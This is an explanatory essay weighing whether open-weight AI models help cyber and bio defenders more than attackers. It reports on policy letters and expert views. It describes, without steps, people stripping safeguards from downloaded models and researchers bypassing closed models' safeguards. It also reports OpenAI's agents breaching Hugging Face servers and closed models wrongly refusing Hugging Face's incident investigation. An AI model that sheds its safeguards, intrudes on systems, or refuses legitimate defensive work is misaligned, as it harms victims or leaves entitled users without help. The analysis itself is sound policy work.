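# The argument that good AI will defend against misuse of open models

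## The argument and the terms it uses

Some developers of artificial intelligence publish their models for anyone to download, run and change. Others keep theirs on servers they control and sell access. Publishing a model also makes it available to criminals, and supporters of open publication often reply that good AI will counter bad AI. In its simplest form, the argument is that if everyone has capable AI, the many defenders will outmatch the few attackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave TIME a version of it in January 2024. He favoured opening the technology as widely as possible so that "the bad guys always trail behind", and then "it's my good AI against your bad AI".

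On this view, open release strengthens defenders enough to offset the misuse it permits. This claim now matters for policy. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July from technology companies, asked US policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", arguing in part that defenders need such models. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison counted 235 companies that had signed by 2 August. Anthropic had not signed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon disputed part of the safety case, as CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

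### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can be used only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor what users do, refuse requests or cut off a user's access.

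The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. News coverage often calls open-weight models "open source". For questions of misuse, the weights are what matter, because they are enough to run and alter the model.

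Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harm. Developers cannot enforce them on a downloaded model, because whoever runs the copy can leave out the filters and monitoring and can change the model until it stops refusing. Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to do this. But as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the model, and people with no special skill can then download that version.

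Releasing a model is also irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual abusers, but this does not remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

### Flaws, attacks and added risk

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to look for such flaws, found one in a widely used database engine, of a type that can let an outsider take control of a computer. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause harm. For the database flaw, it might be a file that makes the engine run an attacker's commands. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about and the software's maker has not yet fixed, named for the number of days the maker has had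 to fix it.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they already had. If 10 in 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with an internet connection, and 25 in 100 complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers who study biological weapons usually measure uplift on harmless stand-in tasks, for legal and safety reasons. Bengio and colleagues describe the results as mixed, with earlier studies finding little or no effect and a more recent one finding that models without safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone. The earlier studies were small, and newer models soon surpassed the ones they tested.

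Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A model that only repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds very little, however alarming its answers look. LeCun used this reasoning in 2024, when he told TIME that current systems regurgitated public data and so did not make bioweapons easier to produce. He added that future systems were "a different story".

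The measure depends heavily on the baseline. If each new open model is compared only with the previous one, every increase can look small while the total grows. Ten releases that each raise overall risk by 2 per cent together raise it by about 22 per cent. Bengio and colleagues warn about this accumulation, as do Tse and colleagues. The second group includes staff of Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open models.

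The offence-defence balance is how easily attackers can cause harm compared with how easily defenders can prevent or limit it. When a bank starts requiring a code from the customer's phone as well as a password, a stolen password becomes much less useful and the balance shifts towards defence. A tool that wrote convincing messages asking customers for the code would shift it back towards offence. The balance depends on the setting and the time, so there is no reason to expect one answer for AI as a whole.

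### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that open models help defenders can mean different things. Here, *B* is the harm that defenders prevent because a model is open, and *M* is the harm that misuse of the open model adds. Both are measured against a world in which the same model stays closed.

The modest claim is that open models help defenders somewhat, or *B* > 0. This is close to undeniable. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. According to CBS News, their safeguards wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so it turned to open-weight models. Hugging Face said that it had to use a Chinese one, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). This is good evidence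 that an open model can do defensive work that closed services refuse. It doesn't show how much attackers gain from the same model, and a closed service with an exemption for verified defenders might also have worked.

The comparative claim is that open models help defenders more than attackers (*B* > *M*). Nvidia took roughly this position when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which describes open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Examples of useful defence, however many, cannot establish this claim, because it also depends on *M*, which is hard to observe. Developers cannot see how people use a model on their own machines.

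The no-restriction claim is that the surplus, *B* − *M*, is large enough that release needs no restriction. This is much stronger than the comparative claim, because a restriction might keep most of the benefit while removing most of the harm. In an invented example, open release prevents 100 units of harm and adds 60, so the surplus is 40 and the comparative claim is true. If giving the model only to vetted defenders would prevent 80 units and add 10, the surplus would be 70, and the no-restriction claim is false. A restriction could also do worse than open release, for instance if the vetting left out most of the people who needed protection, so judging the no-restriction claim requires comparing the two.

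The July letter falls between these claims. Its signatories say that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, which supports the modest claim. They concede that open weights carry real risks and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights, but a reader could accept that and still favour a delay or a test before the most capable models are released. Much of the rest of the letter concerns cost, competition and customers' control over their own data, which would be reasons for openness even if the comparative claim were false.

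### Five premises

The no-restriction claim needs a good deal to go right between the download and the moment when somebody is safer. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

1. Defenders get models as good as the attackers'.
2. They adopt those models as fast as attackers do.
3. The models' help turns into protection at least as readily as into attack.
4. Protection reaches exposed people before the attack does.
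5. The harm that remains is bearable, and society can correct it.

Open release lets attackers and defenders download the same model, but not all of them can run it. The largest open models need expensive hardware and expert staff, as Tse and colleagues note, and this shuts out petty criminals and small hospitals alike. LeCun's argument also requires defenders to have an advantage, not just equal models. He told TIME that "smarter, good AIs" would take down badly behaved ones, as police and armies do with people. The interviewer answered that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. If both sides have the same model, the defenders' advantage has to come from their numbers, their money and computing power, or access to better closed models. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year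 ahead of the best open ones, so defenders have some advantage if they can pay for the closed models and the safeguards allow their work.

Early signs suggest that defenders may be slower than attackers to adopt AI tools, even if both get access on the same day. There is no standard way to assure the quality of these tools, which Bengio and colleagues say makes it difficult for defenders to adopt them in sectors where reliability is essential. A hospital, for example, has to know that an automated repair will not shut down its patient records, whereas an attacker whose tool fails on one target can try the next.

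The third premise concerns what attackers and defenders can each do with the same answer from the same model. A model that finds a flaw helps both, but the attacker still needs an exploit and the defender still needs a fix that breaks nothing else. In a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran for AI systems that find and repair flaws, one system found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted. On its own, that result favours neither side. Defenders have some options with no obvious counterpart in attack. For example, DARPA also funds an effort to translate old programs automatically from the language C into Rust, which would remove a whole class of memory errors instead of fixing them one at a time.

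A fix protects only the machines that are running it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and its reaching users, when attackers can study the fix to learn what it repairs. Tse and colleagues describe a similar race for open models. They write that open weights can speed up defenders, but that the net risk falls only if those defences develop and spread faster than open models improve and attackers gain access to them. Z.ai helped write this, so the condition is unlikely to reflect hostility to open release.

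The last premise is that the attacks defenders fail to stop, however rare, do little enough harm that society can survive and learn from them. People also need time to notice the harm, trace it and respond, and an open release makes tracing harder and withdrawal impossible. How much harm a society can bear varies by place and over time, so Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be acceptable to release into a well-prepared society but not into a fragile one.

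The argument can still hold if some of its premises fail. Slow adoption matters less if the models help defence far more than attack, and an unequal start matters less if fixes spread quickly. The exception is the premise about bearable harm, because good average results do not help if one of the remaining attacks is catastrophic.

### Why software and disease may differ

A software fix is information, so a model can help write it, a computer can test it, and the software's maker can distribute copies worldwide at almost no cost. If an attack still gets through, an organisation with offline backups can often rebuild what it lost. Many systems are harder to fix or restore, especially old ones that people are afraid to switch off, but a model's output can become actual protection in a few steps.

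AI may help researchers detect a disease outbreak early or design a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture, ship and administer the vaccine while the infection spreads. Deaths also can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup. These problems cast particular doubt on the premises about timing and bearable harm. Bengio and colleagues cite one study which suggests that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. They treat the balance in computer security as uncertain. One study is weak evidence, though the delays in responding to an outbreak would also lead one to expect an advantage for offence.

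Physical barriers also slow the attacker. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out difficult procedures, and some experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite argue that these barriers still pose significant challenges for novices. Governments and companies can strengthen them, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If such barriers hold, open release may be tolerable in biology as well, but that would be because materials are controlled, which does little to support the self-correction claim.

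## The case that open models strengthen defenders

People who argue that open models strengthen defenders draw mostly on experience with software. They made their main early arguments in 2023 and 2024 and returned to them in 2026, when open models had nearly caught up with the best closed ones.

### The early statements

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He dismissed four common fears about AI but accepted a fifth, that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduced, he still rejected a ban, arguing that AI is only "math and code" and is already out in the world. He wanted governments and companies to work together to use AI against each risk. That is a reason to try defending with AI,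 but it doesn't show that AI would help defenders more than attackers.

A month later, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, went further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a response to a proposal to license the most advanced models. He thought most people would use powerful models "to create, and to protect". He asked readers whether they would feel safer if the world's leading experts on computer security and biological weapons could all work with the best AI and share their results, or if only a few people at one company could.

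Howard also argued that restricting models would not keep powerful ones away from dangerous people. Weights are just numbers, so a thief can copy them, and a large company or a government could train its own model for roughly $100 million. He expected that under a licensing system, organised criminals and powerful institutions would end up with full models while the public had only a limited service.

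In a December 2023 interview with Wired, Yann LeCun said that open platforms produce systems that are "more secure and perform better". He also said that terrorists who wanted to misuse AI would need 2,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run models, in a place where nobody could detect them. Benzinga's *Here's Why Meta's Chief AI Scientist Is Not Worried About Open Source AI Being Misused* reported the remarks. That many GPUs makes sense for training a large model, but someone who downloads a finished one needs only enough hardware to run it.

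In March 2024 Yann LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the concentration of power in closed systems was "a much bigger danger than everything else". He worried that a few companies would control what everyone reads and hears. Someone could share this worry and favour open models even while believing that such models help attackers more than defenders.

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, distinguished accidental from deliberate harm, TIME reported. He expected openness to reduce accidents because more people could examine the models. He expected defenders to counter deliberate misuse because they would have more computing power. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he wrote, governments and large institutions "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". But on a podcast that year,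 he said that a significant change in capability might make open release unsafe, according to Fortune (2025).

### The letter of July 2026

The open letter of 24 July 2026 made these arguments an industry position. Microsoft and 24 other organisations signed first, including Andreessen's firm and the security company CrowdStrike. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including the large security companies Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. Security companies defend other people's systems for a living, so their support counts for more on this question than that of a company that only sells chips. Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its view of open models, and that Nvidia gains from every new model that creates demand for its hardware. Google and OpenAI fit this pattern less well, since both signed even though they sell mostly closed models.

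Besides arguing that defenders need good tools, the signatories write that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They don't say how capable a model would have to be before it was too dangerous to publish. This is a large omission because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in August, the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

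### Numbers and computing power

The simplest reason for optimism is that defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more GPUs, according to Joshua Saxe (2026) in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. This can matter a great deal in computer security, Saxe's field, because someone searching a program for flaws can usually find more by running the model for longer or running many copies at once. A bank with 1,000 GPUs can therefore examine its software much more thoroughly than a gang with 10, even if both have downloaded the same model.

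Zuckerberg returned to this point in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He expects defenders to get "significantly more intelligence from the same models" because they have more hardware, and in some cases to have better models too.

Defenders benefit from their combined resources only where they share something, such as software. A thousand organisations with 10 GPUs each together have a hundred times the hardware of a gang with 100 GPUs, but the gang has ten times as much as any one of them. If all the organisations use the same web server software, one can find a flaw and the rest can install the fix. But the others' hardware doesn't help an organisation that has left an administrator's login page open to the internet. The argument from numbers is therefore strongest for widely shared software.

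Howard's observation that most people are well-meaning also does not show that they will protect one another, since most of them do no security work. Zuckerberg answers that AI will do it for them. He writes that if only one person had "cybersecurity superintelligence", that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, it would strengthen and update every system. Another possibility is that a large group of vetted defenders has the ability while most attackers do not.

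Zuckerberg is most confident about the long run, after AI has made most of the world's code verifiably secure, but he doesn't say when that will be. For the near term, he proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so it can start protecting critical systems early. This proposal implies that he doesn't think giving everyone the same model on the same day is enough.

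### Control of the systems under attack

Defenders also own what attackers want to break into. Saxe points out that they can check software with AI before they release it. Suppose a company finishes an update on Thursday and publishes it on Friday. On Thursday it can run an open model over the new code and fix the flaws it finds. An attacker who runs the same model on Friday will find much less. The company doesn't need a better model than the attacker's, because it can check the code first.

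Howard made a more general version of the argument. He reasoned that if AI can exploit a weakness in important infrastructure, it can also identify the weakness, so defenders can use AI to learn what needs protection. He admitted that fixing the problem might be much harder than finding it. For example, if it turned out that DNA printers could make a dangerous pathogen, someone would have to secure all of them, though he thought even this would be easier than restricting the world's computers.

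Going first helps defenders much more with new code than with systems already in use, which attackers can examine as soon as they have the model. Saxe's own list of what lets attackers into most networks is mostly old problems, such as out-of-date software, accounts with too many privileges and logins that require only a password. Owners have known how to fix most of these for years. A model could help them work through the backlog, but someone still has to decide that each change is safe and make it.

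Saxe expects defenders to do this quickly because they are already losing. He says a skilled and well-funded team can break into any organisation it chooses by traditional means, so it has less to gain from AI than its victims do. This is a good argument about skilled teams, but it doesn't cover people who can break in only with a model's help.

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of security at the security company Aisle, opposes restricting models but regards those newcomers as the best reason for doing so. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she said the concern was less about elite government hackers than about more people becoming able to carry out sophisticated attacks. She also described the defenders' position very differently from Saxe. She said they are always short of time, people and tools, whereas attackers seldom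 have to worry about budgets or purchasing rules.

Saxe and Baloo can both be right, since defenders as a whole may have plenty of hardware while a typical security team has little. If so, the benefit of open models depends on how many typical teams use them, and the total number of GPUs is a poor measure of that.

### Private use, inspection and adaptation

An organisation can run an open model on its own machines, so its data can stay there. This matters in security because the evidence of an attack often contains passwords or customers' records. Andrew Ng (2026), the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that Hugging Face did not have to send its logs or credentials to another company when it investigated the July 2026 intrusion with an open model. Baloo adds that a security team that depends on a few AI providers is exposed if one of them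 withdraws its service or changes its rules.

Private use of open models clearly benefits defenders, since a hospital can use one without showing its records to the developer. But the developer cannot see a criminal's requests either, which makes misuse hard to detect. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models for this reason.

Supporters also value being able to inspect and modify a model. Outside researchers can study how an open model behaves, find weaknesses and develop safeguards without its maker's permission. Defenders can also train the model further on their own software. Howard cited research in which further training let much smaller models solve difficult problems, and if that holds for security work, organisations with modest hardware could benefit too. But attackers can modify open models too, and Saxe says they can make an open model more useful to them than a closed one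 by removing its safety training and training it for attack.

Inspecting a model can make it safer, for instance by revealing that a certain kind of request reliably defeats its safeguards. Finding and fixing a flaw in a hospital's network is a different task, but the letter's signatories conflate the two when they say that open models let many teams discover and repair vulnerabilities. Evidence that researchers have improved a model's safeguards does not show that they have made anyone's network safer, especially as people who download the model can remove those safeguards.

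The signatories also worry that a few closed models would become single points of failure. If thousands of companies used one model to screen their email, an attacker who learned how to fool it could fool all of them at once. Openness would reduce this danger if it led companies to use a wider range of models, but thousands of companies running copies of one popular open model would have the same problem.

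### What attackers already have

Several people have argued, for different reasons, that restricting access to AI models does little to keep AI tools from attackers. LeCun thought that nobody could keep AI from hostile governments. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that China was good at espionage and that most technology companies were far from being able to stop it from stealing their models. Saxe argues mainly that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, so keeping those closed models from the public takes little away from attackers.

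These arguments are strongest when an equally capable model is already available to download, because publishing another one then adds little risk. They are weaker for a model that is clearly ahead of every open one, because most attackers do not yet have its abilities. Theft could give some attackers those abilities, but publication gives them to everyone, and a government that steals a model has reason to keep it secret. Howard expected stolen weights to spread among criminals, which would weaken this reply, but he gave no example of it happening.

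Saxe also argues that AI able to write deceptive messages has been available for years without transforming attackers' operations. He cites reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as evidence that AI has mostly improved existing methods. This counts against claims that a disaster should already have happened. But part of what AI companies know about misuse comes from monitoring accounts on their own services, which Saxe expects serious attackers not to use. The evidence also mostly concerns models weaker than those of mid-2026.

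Baloo thinks restriction mainly slows defenders, which would make it worse than useless. The ability that helps someone write an exploit also helps a defender judge how serious a flaw is and which one to repair first, so a model that refuses attackers often refuses defenders as well. Large organisations can make up for this with staff and money that small companies and public bodies lack, so she expects restriction to widen the gap between them.

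She proposes judging a tool by whether, overall, it helps defenders more than attackers. She notes that the US government has used similar reasoning to decide whether to disclose a newly found vulnerability or keep it for its own use. Her forecast is more cautious than the letter's. She expects defenders to gain more than attackers from advanced AI over five years, but thinks that "the current momentum favors attackers", and she calls open-weight models "unquestionably both" an insurance policy for defenders and a gift to attackers. If she is right about the timing, a powerful open-weight model could do more harm than good in its first years, and its developer could not take it back.

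### The comparison with open-source software

Nearly everyone who makes the case appeals to the history of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. Howard points to the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, which run much of the internet. Zuckerberg says such systems have proved more secure because more people can find flaws, strengthen the system and upgrade easily.

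The comparison holds well for mistakes that a model's users want corrected. If a company uses an open model that writes insecure code, outside researchers can find the problem and publish a better version, which the company has good reason to install. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that people can fix the flaws in open models because they can see them.

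Researchers can see only part of how an open model was made, though, because developers usually keep the training data and code secret. The weights are also much harder to understand than source code. A programmer can read a faulty line in Linux and correct it, but no single one of a model's billions of weights makes it help with an attack. Researchers have to infer most of what a model will do by testing it.

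The comparison with Linux does not hold for misuse. A flaw in Linux endangers the people who run it, so they want the repaired version. When someone uses an open model to attack a hospital, the attacker runs the model but the hospital is in danger. Researchers may publish a safer version, but the attacker will keep the old one, so Zuckerberg's third reason, easy upgrading, does not apply.

Even in ordinary software, having more people look for flaws does not always lead to more repairs. Baloo describes volunteer maintainers overwhelmed by AI-generated vulnerability reports. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, announced a month's break from reviewing them.

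Howard also invokes security engineers' rule against "security through obscurity", which means relying on secrecy to keep a system safe. The rule is a good reason to let outsiders examine a closed model's safeguards but a poor reason to publish the weights, because a developer can explain how its safeguards work while still controlling who may use the model.

### The comparison with encryption

In the 1990s the US government limited exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Baloo says these limits "primarily delayed defenders" and that restrictions on AI might do the same. Encryption, like model weights, is information that people can copy at almost no cost. Law-abiding companies follow export rules that criminals ignore, so the rules can easily place the greatest burden on the people they should protect.

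But encryption is mostly defensive. A bank that encrypts its customers' records makes them safer and gives nobody a new way into another bank. Criminals can also use encryption to hide, which is a real drawback, but hiding a message is very different from breaking into a computer. A model that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits helps with the break-in itself. Society's gain from the spread of encryption is therefore weak evidence that it would gain from the spread of a tool that people can also use to attack.

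It is also easier to make a substitute for an encryption program than for a leading AI model. A small team of programmers could write an encryption program from published mathematics. Howard estimated that training a leading model cost about $100 million, which far fewer groups could afford, so restricting those few might gain some time. Baloo concedes this when presenting the other side's case, comparing restricted models to export controls on advanced hardware, which are imperfect but may gain time. Zuckerberg supports such controls on chips and believes they have slowed foreign AI companies.

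Baloo gives another example that fits better, recalling that security professionals had to argue against adding their testing tools to the list under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Like AI models, those tools can be used for attack as well as defence. The episode supports her point that broad rules can catch legitimate work, but it doesn't settle whether a narrow rule for the few most capable models would do the same.

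### Which benefits need open weights

Several of these mechanisms would work with a closed model, provided its developer let enough people use it.

| Benefit to defenders | Would wide access to a closed model be enough? |
|---|---|
| More people and more computing power | Largely, if the service is affordable and permits security work |
| Testing code before release | Yes, for organisations willing to send their code to the developer |
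| Private work on sensitive data | Usually not, unless the developer lets customers run the model on their own machines |
| Outside inspection and adaptation | Only as far as the developer allows |
| Avoiding rules that slow defenders | Yes, if the developer relaxes its restrictions on defensive work |

Saxe argues for access to both open and closed models, but for different reasons. He wants companies to offer their best closed models widely for security work, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. He thinks this would give defenders an "unfair advantage" because attackers avoid monitored services. Open releases lack this deterrent, and he accepts that stronger American open models would "give attackers more capability in the shadows".

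He favours releasing them anyway because he fears dependence on China. If American companies stop publishing strong models, he expects much of the democratic world to use Chinese ones, which would then run commands on the computers that society relies on. He considers this a much greater danger than attackers' use of American open models. He may be right, but his reason is supply-chain security, which could justify open release even if it helped attackers more than defenders.

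Zuckerberg's case also depends less on open weights than it appears. His August essay is mainly about giving billions of people access to AI through Meta's products, some free, though he also promises to resume publishing "some open source models". His vision of everyone having an AI that protects their systems could come about largely through a closed service.

Private use and independent control are the defensive benefits that most clearly need open weights. A defender has a strong need for an open model if its closed-model provider blocks legitimate investigations or refuses to handle confidential data, but much less need if the provider reliably supports such work.

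## The case that attackers gain more

Critics of the self-correction claim accept that AI can help defenders. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, agreed in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI could help defend against criminals and against other AI systems, for instance by tracking fraud or detecting pathogens. But he did not trust this alone to be a "silver bullet protection", and he wanted society to reduce the dangers in other ways too, including by limiting access to the most capable systems.

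Dario Amodei made a narrower objection within days of the July 2026 letter. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he disputed that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He also opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His company had become the most prominent holdout from the industry's campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

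The signatories had not quite said that, since their statements about defenders support only the modest claim. But anyone who presents open release as a solution to misuse needs the comparative claim, so Amodei's objection still applies to the argument people draw from the letter. Some people accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that stopping American businesses from using open models would shield AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse, since the people he fears are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

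Neither Bengio nor Amodei has measured whether attackers or defenders gain more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers gain more, at least in the short term. These are informed opinions, but there is little direct evidence on the question. The critics mostly give reasons why the same model might be worth more to an attacker than to a defender, and each reason depends on assumptions about the attack.

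### Choosing the target and the moment

An attacker can choose the most weakly defended of many possible victims. Suppose that AI tools secure 990 of 1,000 clinics against a certain kind of attack. A criminal who only wants a ransom can look for the other ten. The criminal can also choose when to attack, such as on a holiday weekend or in the days after a flaw becomes known, before most clinics have repaired it.

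This advantage is large only if the attacker doesn't much care who the victim is. A spy who wants one ministry's files has to get past that ministry's defences, however weak everyone else's are. The advantage also depends on patience, because a group that can wait a year for an opening gains far more from choosing its moment than one that needs money this week. Zhang proposes that before developers test a model, they describe the attackers they have in mind, including their skill, money and how long they can keep working.

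Defenders can also choose which systems to connect to the internet, plant decoys that no honest user would touch, and leave AI software monitoring their systems over the holiday weekend. They can use AI to find the ten weak clinics before the criminal does. But somebody then has to fix the clinics' security, and it is probably weak because they have nobody to do that work.

In 2023, Bengio wrote that current defences are designed for an attack program that a person has carefully crafted, whereas AI could launch a vast variety of programs at once. Security tools that recognise familiar attacks may work poorly against such variety. Controls that limit what any program can do should work better.

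### When one success is enough

Zhang repeats an old rule of computer security, that attackers need only one successful exploit while defenders must guard against every possible attack. Suppose, for example, that a company has 200 places where an outsider might get in, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a usable flaw. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If AI helps the company remove half of its flaws, the chance falls only to about 63 per cent. To get the chance below 10 per cent, the company would have to remove about 95 per cent of them.

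But after getting in, an intruder usually still has to gain wider privileges, find something valuable, and copy or encrypt it, and defenders may notice at any step. At this stage the defenders have the advantage, because they need to catch the intruder only once. With five steps and a 30 per cent chance of detection at each, about 17 per cent of intruders get through unseen (0.7⁵). If AI monitoring raises the chance of detection at each step to 50 per cent, only about 3 per cent do, a reduction of more than four-fifths.

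Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, and in real networks they often aren't. One stolen administrator's password can take an intruder past several layers, and a single blind spot in the monitoring can hide every step. Defenders also have to respond to what they detect before the damage is done, which becomes harder if AI lets an intruder finish in minutes. Attackers can also try many targets. If 3 per cent of attempts succeed, a gang that tries 100 similar companies has about a 95 per cent chance of breaking into at least one, even though layered defences protect each company very well.

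The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some support to both sides. *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文* (鲍, 2026) summarises an account that Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf wrote for the Financial Times. About 700 of OpenAI's agents broke in with stolen credentials, and their use of them set off alarms for unauthorised access and for attempts to gain wider privileges. Hardly any sensitive data leaked. The monitoring at least detected the intrusion, but the agents were trying to solve a security challenge that OpenAI had set them. Intruders who wanted to steal or destroy as much as possible might have done far more damage in the same time.

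### Tools that fail some of the time

A hospital can't risk an automated repair that fails, but a criminal can profit from a tool that works on one target in twenty, since 1,000 attempts would still yield about 50 victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has made a similar point, that defenders "can't use AI in the same way attackers can", according to a September report by its technology chief (Whitehouse 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

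Some attackers lose a lot when an attempt fails. A clumsy attempt can crash the target program, alert the victim and reveal a secret method that took months to find. Spies who hope to stay hidden for a year need reliable tools almost as much as a hospital defending its network does. Reliability matters least to people who attack in bulk and don't care who notices.

Defenders also have plenty of work in which mistakes do little harm. If a model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, an engineer may lose an afternoon. If it proposes a bad repair, the engineer can catch the problem by testing the repair on a copy of the system. The attacker's greater tolerance for mistakes is therefore an advantage mainly in tasks where software acts on live systems unchecked. That advantage may also shrink as models improve, because a more reliable tool lets a hospital automate work it previously had to leave to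 people, while criminals were already using the unreliable version. The attacker's freedom to choose a target would not shrink for this reason.

### Stopping one attack and stopping millions

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that good defences spread and that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He also told CNBC that open source is the fastest way to put the capabilities defenders need "in everyone's hands", as reported in ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026).

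Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said Delangue's claim about stopping millions of attacks was overstated. He said the industry should not openly release dangerous capabilities, because attackers move faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Delangue's claim fits services that one organisation runs for many people. When a large email provider learns to recognise a fraudulent message, it can block the message for all its customers that day without any of them having to act. But Papadatos's hospital runs its own servers, some attached to equipment that staff hesitate to change. A defence that worked elsewhere helps the hospital only after someone has obtained it, adapted it and checked that nothing breaks. A gang that finds a working method can copy it as easily as defenders copy a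 fix, and it doesn't have to install anything in most of the places it attacks.

The claim also depends on the next million attacks resembling the first. A filter that blocks one fraudulent message may miss a reworded version, and AI makes rewording nearly effortless. Replacing a whole class of unsafe code would avoid this weakness, but it takes much longer than changing a filter.

Wolf seems to recognise the problem of deployment, since he wants the AI community to build open-weight models specifically for defence and get them into wide use before the next attack. Publishing such a model would make it available everywhere at once, but organisations would take longer to start using it, especially those without a team like Hugging Face's.

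Both sides also cite the behaviour of the same model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Hugging Face used a version of it for its July investigation and complained that closed models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 doesn't distinguish investigators from attackers either, and it helps both, which made it valuable to Hugging Face in an emergency but is also why Papadatos worries about who else has it.

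### Releases that nobody can withdraw

Users can bypass the safeguards on closed models too. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to do this with xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, across many kinds of request. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), accepted that people can abuse closed systems, but pointed out that developers can fix newly discovered weaknesses in them, but not in open models already in circulation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls the open release of a model with dangerous capabilities "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

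Irreversibility matters most when people are unsure which side will gain. Suppose releasing a model has a 60 per cent chance of doing 50 units of good a year and a 40 per cent chance of doing 50 units of harm. Over five years, releasing it now has an expected value of 50 units. Keeping it closed for a year, learning which is true, and then releasing it only if it would do good has an expected value of 120. Someone who thinks release would probably help could therefore still reasonably prefer to wait.

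The calculation depends on learning something during that year. Watching a closed model in use would reveal more about what it can do than about what criminals would do with an unmonitored copy. The calculation also leaves out other developers. If somebody else publishes an equally capable model in March, a company that waits until December has prevented little misuse and has withheld its own model from defenders. Supporters of open release can also argue that a model's power to harm declines with time, at least in computer security. Once people have repaired the flaws it can find, copies of the model are less useful to criminals. How quickly that happens depends on how fast people make repairs and how many machines are never repaired.

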